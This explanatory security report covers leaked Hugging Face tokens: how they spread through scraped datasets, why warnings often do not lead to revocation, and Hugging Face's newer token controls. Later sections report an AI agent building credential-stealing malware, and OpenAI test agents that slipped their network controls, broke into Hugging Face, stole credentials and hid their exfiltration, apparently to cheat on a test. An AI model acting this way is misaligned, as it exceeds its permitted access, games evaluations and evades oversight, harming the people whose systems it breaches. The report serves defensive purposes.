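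The team traced most of the 787 tokens to their source. About 700 had leaked elsewhere before someone collected them by accident as part of a larger body of text or code. In another 63 cases, the owners had leaked the tokens in their own datasets. These were usually the tokens they used for uploading to the Hub, left in a notebook, cache file or backup that they had uploaded by mistake.

These 63 are fewer but more worrying for anyone who uses the datasets. A token that a publisher uses for uploads probably has write access to the dataset that contains it, so anyone who downloads the dataset could use the token to alter it. A token that arrived with scraped code may belong to a student with one abandoned model.

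In a case similar to the laboratory's code instruction dataset, the head of product at an AI infrastructure startup had left a token in the company's text-to-SQL benchmark, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries. The token had write access to the whole account. In another case, a person who administered several organizations that publish pretraining data had exposed a write token in one of their datasets. The team also found corporate upload tokens in datasets from a data-labeling company and from researchers at two AI labs.

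The scan also found 349 live GitHub tokens, 223 of which gave write access to all of their owners' repositories. An attacker could use one of these to insert insecure code directly into other people's programs, which would be quicker than altering a dataset and waiting for someone to train a model on it.

Truffle Security tested the credentials and looked at some basic account information, such as database size, but did not read or change any stored data. Ayrey does not report any misuse of the 787 tokens. He withholds the names of the people and companies involved, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot check whether a particular dataset was at risk.

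### How one key reaches a thousand datasets

A key usually leaks in a GitHub repository, on a web page or in a conversation with a chatbot. A program that collects training data then copies the page or file, and someone publishes the collection as a dataset. When other people build datasets from this one, they copy the key along with the surrounding text, unless someone scans for it and removes it.

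Suppose the researcher with the weekly notebook publishes it on GitHub with her write token in the first cell. A research group copies millions of public repositories, including hers, into a code collection on the Hub. A second group extracts all the notebooks from that collection, and a third combines them with web pages in a dataset for training a general model. Her token is now in three datasets, and it remains in all of them even if she deletes the notebook from GitHub.

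Judging by Ayrey's figures, this is common. About 44% of the live credentials were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in at least ten. Of the latter, 99.3% had passed through one of the large scraped collections. Two almost identical uploads of an educational subset of The Stack shared all 19,977 of their live keys.

The most widely copied key was for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains. Someone had pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that became part of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. From there, the key spread to 1,131 datasets, where it appeared in 10,162 places. Another chat collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained a Brazilian lending company's cloud storage key, which was copied into other datasets about 18 times.

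Chat logs are an unexpected source because the person who pasted the key did not think they were publishing anything. They were probably asking for help with a program and included the whole file.

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is another frequent source. Truffle Security had already found about 12,000 live keys and passwords in 400 terabytes of the archive. It did not blame the organization behind Common Crawl, since the archive is a snapshot of pages that were already public. The Stack also contains material that was already public, although a publisher could still scan a collection before releasing it.

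If the owner of the Infura key revokes it, every copy stops working at once, because they are all the same key. Ayrey acknowledges this late in his article, but his earlier statement that revoking the key at the source does nothing about the other 1,130 copies is misleading. The copies matter because nobody can realistically delete them all.

### Why warnings often don't lead to revocation

Hugging Face had been scanning uploads and emailing people about live secrets for well over a year when Truffle Security found the 787 tokens. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026) that "an alert is only the beginning" and that a leaked key remains vulnerable until someone replaces it.

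According to Chaumond, Hugging Face emails the dataset's publisher, who often isn't the token's owner. For about 700 of the 763 tokens that Truffle Security could trace, the publisher had no connection with the owner. The publisher of a code collection with thousands of leaked keys is unlikely to track down each owner. Hugging Face knows who owns each of its own tokens and could email that person too, but neither Chaumond nor Ayrey mentions it doing so.

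Some publishers may not have received an email either. The scanner checks files when someone adds or modifies them, so a dataset unchanged since September 2024 might never have set off an alert. Publishers can also turn the emails off.

Ayrey nevertheless believes that many people received a warning and ignored it. He describes credentials that were "detected, notified, but never revoked" as a big part of the problem. He doesn't say how many of the publishers or owners had received a warning, so readers can't tell from his scan how often Hugging Face's emails work.

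Another Truffle Security study, *Leaked and Still Live*, measured the response to warnings more directly, though on GitLab and Bitbucket, two competitors of GitHub. In the fall of 2025, the company scanned both sites and found about 22,000 live secrets. It notified users and the services that had issued the secrets. When it tested the secrets again six months later, it found that 80.9% still worked.

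The researchers also used the repositories' histories to see what developers had done about the leaks:

| What the developer did | Share of cases | Why this didn't solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | Nobody had cancelled it |
| Replaced it in the current file | 33% | The old version remained in the history |
| Removed it, then added a secret again | 5.9% | The developer had gone back to writing secrets in the code |
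| Deleted the repository or made it private | 2.3% | Other people might already have copied it |
| Rewrote the repository's history | 0.9% | The site still kept the old commit |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some cases must fall into two categories.

About a third of the developers therefore noticed the leak and removed the secret from the file, but left it working. They probably thought this solved the problem, so a second warning might not help unless it explained that they had to cancel the secret itself.

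It is less clear why 63.7% did nothing. Some may have decided that the secret was unimportant. But Truffle Security says in its announcement of a webinar on the study that most developers do not know that a secret has leaked. Since the company had tried to inform this group, that suggests many of the messages went unread or to old addresses. Similarly, almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies failed to arrive or got no answer. Gu and colleagues had to post public requests for contact details in some apps' discussion sections before they could send a private warning.

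Companies that know about a leak don't always act either. The Hacker News (2025), reporting on GitGuardian's figures for old secrets that still work, suggests that some organizations lack the staff, procedures or urgency to replace them.

This delay gives other people time to find the secret. Truffle Security tested how quickly this happens by publishing decoy cloud keys that trigger an alert when someone tries to use them. The key on GitHub attracted 43 attempts within an hour, the one on GitLab attracted 2, and the one on Bitbucket attracted none in two days. The test used one repository on each site and did not include the Hub, so it doesn't show how quickly strangers would try a token in a dataset. On GitHub, though, if the owner doesn't read the warning until the next morning, someone else has probably already tried the secret.

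### What the issuer can do

The service that issued a secret can cancel it without waiting for the owner. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of The Stack v3, which contains files from 224 million public repositories. The team tested the credentials in July 2026, almost a year after the last of the code was copied, and found that 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days.

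GitHub already forwards many of the secrets it finds to the companies that issued them. It recommends that those companies treat the secrets as compromised, but does not require them to cancel anything. Whether a leaked secret still works depends heavily on the issuer. According to *Репозитории на GitHub раскрывают более 543 000 учетных данных*, a 2026 article in the Russian magazine Хакер, only one of the 101,886 tokens for npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages, still worked. For Google Cloud service accounts, 69,041 of 126,963 keys (about 54%) still worked.

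The difference probably comes from how long the tokens last, since JavaScript developers are unlikely to be so much more careful than Google's customers. npm probably cancels exposed tokens or lets them expire, while many of Google's keys last until someone cancels them. Ayrey's scan of the Hub fits this explanation, since it found no live tokens for npm or for PyPI, npm's Python counterpart.

An issuer can also restrict a leaked key without disabling it. In another Truffle Security study, Amazon's cloud service had flagged 929 of the leaked keys as compromised and restricted what they could do. According to Help Net Security, all 929 could still be used to log in, some more than three years later.

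Hugging Face automatically cancels its own tokens only when they belong to an Enterprise organization and appear in a public repository or storage bucket. Ayrey says the 787 tokens were not covered because their owners had leaked them from other accounts or the tokens were in scraped data.

Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now cancel it, so Truffle Security could have canceled all 787 itself. Ayrey doesn't say whether it did. He writes that the company gave Hugging Face the findings before publishing them and was asking issuers to cancel their customers' keys in bulk. By December 2026, Truffle Security's research page, *The Dig*, was advertising a program to get issuers to cancel 1.4 million live secrets. The illustration includes Hugging Face among the issuers.

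### Why the counts show no trend

The searches since 2023 differ so much that their totals cannot show whether leaks of Hugging Face tokens have become more or less common.

| Search | Where the researchers looked | Test of whether tokens worked | Hugging Face tokens | Tokens with write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 2023 | GitHub and the Hub, through their search functions | Identity endpoint | 1,681 working | Those of 655 users |
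| Wiz, 2025 | GitHub accounts of leading AI companies and their staff | "Verified", method not described | At least 1 working | Not stated |
| Gu and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Code and container images of 972,546 demo apps | None reported | 125 found | Not stated |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | All public datasets on the Hub | Request to the issuer | 787 working | 237 |

Lasso's total of 1,681 tokens and Truffle Security's 787 are not a sound basis for saying that the problem has halved. Lasso apparently found most of its tokens on GitHub, while Truffle Security searched only datasets on the Hub, not models or Spaces. A secondhand summary put Lasso's total for the Hub at 370, but comparing that with 787 to conclude that the problem has doubled would also be unsound.

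The Hub also grew from about 250,000 datasets when Lasso searched it to about 815,000 when Truffle Security did, so twice as many tokens would mean fewer per dataset. Truffle Security could also read compressed tables that Lasso's text searches probably missed, which would raise its count even if the number of exposed tokens had stayed the same.

Even counts from the same company can differ widely. Ayrey reports 3,343 live keys for Amazon's cloud service in the Hub's datasets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, which describes a Truffle Security study from August 2026, gives 8,482. The article does not explain the difference. The later study may have been better at matching the two parts that make up each key.

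*The Stack v3* study found 3.72 live credentials per million files last changed in 2014 and 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025. Truffle Security presents this as a rising rate of leaks, but the team tested all the credentials in July 2026. Owners and issuers had had 12 years to cancel the credentials from 2014 and only about a year to cancel the newest ones, so the rate of live credentials would rise towards the present even if people had leaked them at a constant rate.

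GitGuardian's annual count of Hugging Face keys leaked on public GitHub barely changed between 2024 and 2025. This count comes closest to a fair comparison because it applies one company's methods to the same site each year. But it counts leaked keys whether or not they still work, and it is incomplete. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), GitGuardian's totals depend on which secrets its detectors recognize, how it treats duplicates, and whether it tests the secrets.

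Most of these figures come from Wiz, Truffle Security and GitGuardian, which sell products that scan for leaks and so have a reason to publish large totals. Gu and colleagues work at Tsinghua University and the security firm QI-ANXIN. Truffle Security's headline figure of 221,303 includes thousands of logins for small practice databases. Its count of Hugging Face tokens seems more reliable, since each token had to pass a test, and Ayrey also reports which types of token the team did not find.

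Hugging Face said in 2023 that all 1,681 tokens Lasso had found were invalid. If so, none of the 787 working tokens can be among them. Some of the 787 may be new, and others may already have been in a data file that Lasso couldn't search.

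## 2025 and 2026: tokens stolen by malware and intruders

Truffle Security, Wiz and the other researchers looked for tokens that people had published, usually by accident. Thieves can also steal tokens that were kept private, either from the owner's computer or from Hugging Face's systems, and scanning public files can't detect these thefts.

### Saved tokens that other users of a computer could read

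When a member logs in through Hugging Face's Python library, huggingface_hub, the library saves their token in a file. Until 2026, every user of the computer could read that file on most systems, according to *pypi huggingface-hub 1.16.0*, a copy of the library's release notes. The same was true of a second file, which stores the tokens of people with several accounts.

Version 1.16.0, released in 2026, lets only the owner read the two files. In *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure*, the security company Aikido lists versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 as affected and rates the risk as medium. A medium rating seems about right, because the thief needs an account or a running program on the same computer, and access to the victim's home folder. Few strangers have that on a personal laptop, but it is more likely on the servers that many research groups share.

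Suppose the researcher with the weekly notebook deletes her write token from it and logs in on her laboratory's shared server instead. If the server lets users read files in each other's home folders, any of them could copy the token from hers and change the same 43 repositories.

The new version corrects the file's permissions only when it next saves a token, so a member who updates the library but doesn't log in again still has a readable file. Anyone who copied the token earlier can also keep using it. A member who has worked on a shared machine would do best to cancel the old token and log in with a new one.

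Neither Aikido nor the release notes mention anyone stealing a token this way. The new permissions don't protect against malware running under the owner's account, which can open any file the owner can.

### Fake models that steal credentials

Some models on the Hub include code that runs on the user's computer if the user allows it. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had used this feature to publish malware (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

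A new account had published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials. The program collected the settings that a server passes to its software, which often include access tokens and passwords, and uploaded them to a Hub repository that the attacker controlled. A server that runs models contacts the Hub constantly, so this traffic could easily look normal.

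The attacker had put a write token for their own account in the malware to make the upload work. Anyone who read the published files could have copied the token.

The agent became the first victim when it tested the malware on its own machine, fourteen seconds after uploading the model, and published its own OpenAI key and database password. The leaked data showed that the agent was ARTEX, which is designed to carry out cyberattacks and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

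Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name with a fake Mistral model. This one contained no model weights, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag it. The scanner looks for harmful pickle files, which the first fake had included but this one did not.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. Two were the fake models, nine were for testing, and two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found the last two empty, so it knows of no real victim. The empty repositories and the short time the models were online are fairly good evidence that the campaign failed.

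If someone had run one of the models, the danger to other people's repositories would have depended on which token was on the machine. A server that only runs public models doesn't need a Hugging Face token, and one that runs private models needs only read access. A developer who reuses a personal write token there gives the malware far more access than the server needs. ThreatRoundup also recommends blocking these servers from uploading to the Hub, which would have stopped this malware from sending out what it stole.

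### Did the package worms take Hugging Face tokens?

On May 11, 2026, a worm (malware that spreads itself) known as Mini Shai Hulud compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including one from the AI company Mistral.

According to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*, the worm looked for Amazon cloud keys, GitHub tokens, and secrets from two systems that companies use to run servers and store passwords. Expel does not list Hugging Face tokens among the worm's targets. VentureBeat reports that the Mistral package downloaded malware disguised as Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for running models, but the disguise shows only that the attackers expected their victims to recognize the name.

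It is therefore unclear whether the worm collected Hugging Face tokens. People who install Mistral's package are more likely than most developers to have one, and an attacker with a stolen GitHub token could also find a Hugging Face token if the owner had left it in a private repository. Anyone whose computer ran the worm should replace their Hugging Face token, which takes only a few minutes.

The worm also stole short-lived credentials. VentureBeat reports that the attackers' program took an identity token from an automated job while the job was running, then used it to publish packages directly. The job's tests had failed and it had skipped publishing, but 84 signed packages still reached npm. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use a token, but it doesn't help if malware is already running inside the job that receives it.

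### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. The test measured how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which they had guessed Hugging Face might host.

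The agents got into Hugging Face through malicious datasets, which its servers processed automatically. One method made a server return its own files, including secrets and tokens. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry into the production systems to July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, the agents had also found and used other people's publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare files for the attack, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. AI agents can therefore find and use leaked credentials without a person choosing the target.

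Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes it, as do Dubach and SOC Prime. They describe several kinds of stolen credential:

| What the agents obtained | What it let them do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A credential shared by several clusters (groups of servers) | Act as administrator on those clusters | noze |
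| A key for signing identity tokens | Create new, valid tokens of their own | noze |
| A key for Hugging Face's private network | Connect their own machines to the network | SOC Prime |
| A GitHub app's access | Change source code and open pull requests | noze |
| A stored secret containing 136 keys | Not stated | Dubach |

The signing key made the cleanup harder because someone who had it could create new tokens after the stolen ones were canceled. Hugging Face would have had to replace the key as well. noze doesn't say which Hugging Face systems would have accepted the forged tokens.

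Some defenses worked. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. SOC Prime adds that network restrictions kept the agents out of the Hub's main production database, which presumably contains members' account records. OpenAI first said its models had breached Hugging Face's production database, but Hugging Face later clarified that they had reached a separate internal database used for processing datasets.

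### Could the stolen credentials change public repositories?

The agents had confirmed write access to some of Hugging Face's own source code on GitHub, which was serious because many developers install the company's software. Neither Hugging Face's first disclosure nor the summaries by noze, Dubach and SOC Prime say whether any stolen credential gave write access to members' models and datasets on the Hub.

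The Hub adds its own Parquet copies to other people's dataset repositories, so at least one internal service must be able to write to those repositories. The agents entered through the servers that process datasets. If those servers also make the Parquet copies, the agents may have been able to reach a credential for writing them. This is an inference from how the Hub works, and such a credential might be able to change only the copies.

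Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens and had begun replacing other secrets as a precaution. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives some outside support for this. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

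The agents had encoded the data they sent out, which made it difficult to tell which credentials to replace. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding. A company that relied on the first search alone could have left most of the stolen secrets active.

Hugging Face also advised its members to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The advice to review activity was an improvement on its notice about the 2024 Spaces intrusion.

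### How Hugging Face concluded that nobody had altered public files

On July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It was more definite in its July 27 report, whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. There, Hugging Face acknowledged that the agents had accessed five datasets apparently related to the test, but stated that no other models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected".

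In the meantime, investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They did this by matching Hugging Face's own records with some of the agents' logs, which they recovered from an outside server the agents were using as a base. The two sets of records together are better evidence than either alone, because an action missing from one might appear in the other.

The evidence against tampering is strongest for Hugging Face's software. noze reports that the published packages and container images matched their expected hashes, a check that would have revealed changed files. A review of the source code also found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to automated jobs.

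The summaries don't describe a similar comparison for the public repositories on the Hub, and Hugging Face's conclusion about those seems to depend on the logs. The company wouldn't need to compare every file, since it could list the commits made while the agents had access and check which credentials made them. It may have done this, but the summaries don't mention it.

Hugging Face's count may be incomplete because it includes only the actions the company could recover from its logs, and noze notes that the agents spent part of the last day cleaning up after themselves. Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, but noze, writing after the July 27 report, still considered independent confirmation an open question. Dubach cautions that the finding that no unauthorized software was released doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to release any.

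Tampering is less likely because the agents apparently wanted the answers to a test, and altering someone's code dataset would not have helped them get those. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it requested only a simulation. This doesn't cover uploads to the Hub, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

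This evidence makes it unlikely that the agents altered a public model or dataset, but doesn't rule it out. Owners can check for unexpected commits from July 11 to 13 and compare the current files with a copy from before the intrusion.

### Has anyone used a stolen token to alter a popular repository?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone hijacking an account to change an existing popular model or dataset. The attacker created new repositories for the fake Llama and Mistral models. A fake OpenAI repository from May 2026 was also new, and it reached the Hub's list of trending uploads before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. That malware also collected credentials and tokens from the computers of people who ran it.

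An attacker can impersonate OpenAI without a stolen token, but a careful visitor can see that the repository belongs to the wrong account. If an attacker changed a real OpenAI repository, the owner's name would be correct.

Lasso, HiddenLayer and Truffle Security did not report a hijacking either. But they were mainly looking for exposed tokens and unsafe services, and did not search the Hub's commit histories for suspicious changes, so they could have missed one.

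Attackers value a trusted name. Mini Shai Hulud put malware into new versions of real packages, which developers installed because they already used them. But a malicious package can steal passwords within seconds, so a thief who wants money quickly has little reason to alter a dataset and wait. Someone who wants to plant a hidden flaw in a particular company's software might be more willing to wait.

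The lack of a reported case is therefore better evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. If someone had replaced a popular model with malware or deleted a well-known dataset, users would probably have noticed and complained. An edit like the one to the laboratory's 250 rows would leave a public commit, but could pass for a routine update. An owner who discovered the change might also restore the old version without telling anyone why.

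Hugging Face is in the best position to find out whether anyone else used the exposed tokens to upload files. For each token that researchers have reported, such as the 237 write tokens in Truffle Security's scan, it could search its server records for uploads from unfamiliar locations while the token was public.

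## What limits a Hugging Face token in 2026

The harm someone can do with a stolen token depends on which repositories it covers and how long it keeps working. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face added ways to limit both. Most of them help only members who opt in, and several require a paid plan.

### Fine-grained tokens can still be broad

Members can create read, write and fine-grained tokens. Hugging Face recommends using only fine-grained tokens in production. For example, if a company's application needs one gated model, whose publisher decides who may download it, a fine-grained token can grant access to that model without exposing the private models of the employee who created the token.

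Choosing permissions one by one takes time, so a member in a hurry may prefer the simpler write token. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (July 14, 2026) announced five ready-made sets of permissions: Read-Only, Inference (for running models), CI/CD (for automated jobs), Write, and Full Access. The website summarizes what the token will be able to do, and the member can add organizations with one click.

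This makes both narrow and broad tokens easier to create. "Fine-grained" describes how a member sets the permissions, which can still be broad. If the researcher with the weekly notebook picked Full Access and added both of her organizations, the token would presumably reach the same 43 repositories as her old write token.

The presets may help most through tutorials, which can link to a page with a preset already selected. A tutorial on downloading a private model could link to the Read-Only preset, so a reader who followed it without thinking would get a token that can't change anything.

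A token can't do more than its owner can, so an organization can limit a token by limiting its owner's access. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, administrators can now invite an outside collaborator from a private repository's settings page. The collaborator can read or write only the repositories in the same resource group, so leaking their classic write token wouldn't endanger the organization's other repositories.

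### Classic tokens have outlived the promise to retire them

In May 2024, Hugging Face said it would completely deprecate classic read and write tokens "in the near future". It still offered both in August 2026, and its instructions recommended a write token for anyone who needed to upload files, with no warning that write tokens were due to be deprecated. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a retirement date.

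Organizations still accept classic tokens unless an administrator changes the setting. Those on the cheaper Team plan can now refuse them, which only Enterprise customers could do in 2024.

Hugging Face does not appear to have said which features fine-grained tokens still lack, so outsiders can't tell whether it is working on adding them or has changed its mind. The risk of breaking existing programs is a good reason to retire classic tokens slowly, but a weaker reason to keep issuing new ones.

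After OpenAI's agents broke in that July, Hugging Face advised members to replace their access tokens but announced no change to the token types. A member who refreshed a classic write token presumably got a new one with the same access.

### Ordinary tokens don't expire

A personal access token works "until revoked", according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*. Hugging Face does not appear to let members set an expiry date, so a token pasted into a notebook in 2023 still works unless someone has revoked it.

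Members no longer need to create a permanent token to log in from the command line. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a default method in which the member opens a web page, enters a short code and approves the request. The library then saves a token that expires "after a while", but renews it automatically as long as the member keeps using it. Members can still paste in a permanent token if they prefer.

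It is unclear how much this helps against theft. A thief who copied only the token would lose access when it expired, but one who also copied whatever the library uses to renew it might keep access. The documentation doesn't explain how renewal works.

Passkeys, another recent addition, let members log in to the website with a fingerprint or a security key instead of a password. Like two-factor authentication, they don't stop someone from using a stolen token.

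### How a Trusted Publisher replaces a stored token

Many projects upload files with an automated job that runs on a service such as GitHub Actions, either on a schedule or whenever someone changes the code. The job used to need a permanent Hugging Face token, which the owner stored with that service. On June 8, 2026, Hugging Face introduced an alternative that PyPI and npm already had (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). Larson, who works at the Python Software Foundation, says its purpose is to remove the need to share long-lived and possibly very powerful tokens with outside systems.

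Suppose the researcher moves her weekly upload out of the notebook and into a GitHub Actions job. She first opens her dataset's settings on the Hub and adds the job as a Trusted Publisher, entering the name of the GitHub repository, the branch and the workflow file, which contains the job's instructions. Each week, the following then happens:

1. GitHub gives the running job an identity token, a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow file the job comes from.
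2. The job sends the identity token to Hugging Face, along with the name of the dataset it wants to change.
3. Hugging Face checks that GitHub really signed the statement, that GitHub issued it for use with Hugging Face, and that the details match what the researcher entered.
4. If everything matches, Hugging Face sends back an access token that can write to that dataset and nothing else. It stops working after 60 minutes.

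The details must match exactly, with no patterns allowed, so Hugging Face won't accept a job on a branch called main-2 in place of one on main. A job that needs more than an hour has to repeat the exchange, which the Python library does automatically, according to Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 1.19.0*. PyPI's equivalent tokens last only 15 minutes. Hugging Face may have chosen a longer period because model files can take a long time to upload.

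The researcher no longer has a Hugging Face token to store, so she can't publish one by accident. But anyone who can change the job on GitHub can now change her dataset. Ayrey found 130 live GitHub tokens in the Hub's public datasets, and these tokens could rewrite workflow files. Someone who stole such a token for her GitHub repository could make the job upload altered rows, and Hugging Face would accept them because the job's identity would be genuine.

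A dataset owner can limit which GitHub jobs can get a Hugging Face token. If she enters only the repository's name, a job on any of its branches can get one. If she also enters a branch, such as main, and the workflow file, as Hugging Face recommends, a thief has to change that file on that branch. GitHub can require a colleague to approve such changes, a form of review that the Hub itself does not appear to offer. This protects the dataset only if nobody can bypass the job, and any member with the write role can still upload to the Hub directly.

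Trusted Publishers also make a dataset's commit history easier to check. Hugging Face credits uploads made this way to a system user marked [OIDC], after the identity standard, and includes a reference to the job that made them. If a dataset normally receives only such commits, one under a member's name stands out.

Setting up a Trusted Publisher does not delete existing tokens. The researcher still has to delete the old write token in her account settings, or the copy in her notebook will keep working. If she thinks an intruder has been in her account, she should also check the list of Trusted Publishers, because an intruder who added one could keep getting new tokens after she deleted the stolen one.

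Members can also add a publisher to their own account for jobs that only need to download gated models. The resulting token also lasts an hour, and it can't write anything or read private repositories.

### Accounts that belong to an organization

On June 12, 2026, Hugging Face gave Enterprise customers a way to keep programs from depending on a departing employee's token, a problem frisokingma had asked about long before. Hugging Face's *Service Accounts for Enterprise organizations* (2026) describes accounts for automated programs. The organization owns these accounts, and they don't use a paid seat. They can use only fine-grained tokens, which administrators create, replace and cancel.

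This is a clear improvement on the old organization tokens, which ordinary members may have been able to view. But a service account's token keeps working after the people who handled it have left. A departing engineer's personal tokens lose access to the organization automatically, but if the engineer kept a copy of the service account's token, an administrator has to remember to replace that token.

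Enterprise organizations can also issue tokens to their members through an internal system. Hugging Face's *Token Exchange for Organizations (RFC 8693)* suggests using this to give automated jobs short-lived tokens with limited permissions.

### Anyone who finds a token can cancel it

In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* described only email warnings about secrets in uploaded files. By late August, Hugging Face had added to it that anyone can cancel a leaked Hugging Face token, even someone else's.

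Anyone who finds an exposed token can send it to a web address that requires no account, and can send several at once. Each valid token immediately stops working. Its owner gets an email and has to create a new one.

The reply is the same whether or not the submitted strings were real tokens. If it listed the matches, someone with many strings could learn which were real. The precaution seems sensible but minor, because a thief would not want to test a token by destroying it, and the identity endpoint that Lasso used already shows whether a token works. An honest finder gets no confirmation, but could check with the identity endpoint afterwards.

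GitHub has a similar system for cancelling its own exposed tokens, which it extended to more token types in March. To prevent abuse, people who haven't logged in can make at most 60 requests an hour, with up to 1,000 tokens in each (GitHub, 2026). When GitHub cancels a token, it records this in the owner's security log and sends a notice explaining that someone reported the token as exposed.

A stranger can break someone's program without asking, but only if they already have the token. A malicious person with a write token could do far worse, such as deleting the dataset.

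Administrators have two other ways to stop a token, both of which affect only their own organization:

| Action | Who can take it | Where the token stops working | Can the same token work again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or refreshing the token | Its owner | Everywhere | No |
| Submitting it to the open endpoint | Anyone who has the token | Everywhere | No |
| Denial | An administrator whose organization requires approval (Team or Enterprise) | In that organization | Yes, if an administrator approves it later |
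| Organization revocation | An administrator of an Enterprise organization | In that organization | Not in that organization |

Suppose an administrator of the researcher's laboratory finds her notebook. Revoking the token only for the laboratory would protect its 30 repositories but leave her own dataset and the volunteer project's 12 repositories exposed. The administrator should also submit the token to the open endpoint, or do that instead. Revoking a token only for the laboratory is more useful when the laboratory no longer wants to accept a member's legitimate token, or when the administrator can see the token in the organization's list but doesn't have the secret string.

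### What each plan includes

| Control | Free | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained tokens and presets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted Publishers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scanning of pushes, with an emailed warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancellation by anyone who finds the token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of tokens that can access the organization | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing classic tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
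| Requiring approval for fine-grained tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revoking a member's token for the organization | No | No | Yes |
| Service accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Issuing tokens to members automatically | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic cancellation of leaked tokens | No | No | Yes |

Free members therefore have good tools for making their own tokens safer, but they can't make anyone else use those tools. The volunteer project's founder can switch to a Trusted Publisher and still lose the project's main dataset because a member left a classic token in a notebook.

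When a member requests approval for a token, Hugging Face emails up to five administrators. But when an administrator creates a fine-grained token, it works immediately, with no review and no message to anyone, even though administrators' tokens can do the most damage.

### The notebook leak under four set-ups

Suppose the 80,000-row code instruction dataset is one of the laboratory's 30 repositories, and a stranger finds the notebook the researcher published. The changes the stranger can make depend on how the researcher and the laboratory had set things up.

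| Set-up | What the stranger could change | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Classic write token, free plan | All 43 repositories, including the laboratory's code dataset | Until someone cancels the token |
| Fine-grained token for her own dataset | Her own dataset | Until someone cancels the token |
| Enterprise laboratory that admits only approved fine-grained tokens | With a classic token: her own dataset and the volunteer project's 12 repositories. With an approved token for the code dataset: the code dataset | Until someone cancels the token |
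| Trusted Publisher for her own dataset | Nothing, because the notebook contains no token | Not applicable |

With a classic token, the stranger could edit the laboratory's 250 rows, and nothing would stop the token from working years later. The researcher might get a warning email if she published the notebook on the Hub and hadn't turned those warnings off.

The **fine-grained token** protects the laboratory's code dataset because that dataset is not on the token's list. If she had created the token to update that dataset instead, the stranger could alter those 250 rows as easily as with a classic token.

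The Enterprise laboratory is safe from classic tokens. But if the weekly job needs to update the code dataset, an administrator has good reason to approve a token with write access to it, and approval doesn't stop someone from putting that token in a notebook.

Hugging Face's automatic cancellation for Enterprise organizations would probably stop that token within moments if she uploaded the notebook to the laboratory's page on the Hub, but probably not if she uploaded it to her personal account or to GitHub.

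With a Trusted Publisher, an attacker would have to copy a token from the job while it was running, for example from a public log where the job had printed it. That token would cover one dataset and last at most an hour, which is much better than a permanent token but still enough time to replace a file.

The time limit also applies only to the token. The altered file stays on main until someone notices it, and everyone who downloads the dataset without pinning an earlier commit gets the altered rows in the meantime.

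A Trusted Publisher needs a service that can confirm the job's identity, so it doesn't suit a researcher who runs a notebook by hand on a laptop. A fine-grained token limited to one dataset is probably the best choice in that case, if the researcher keeps it out of the notebook.

### Which plans do dataset owners use?

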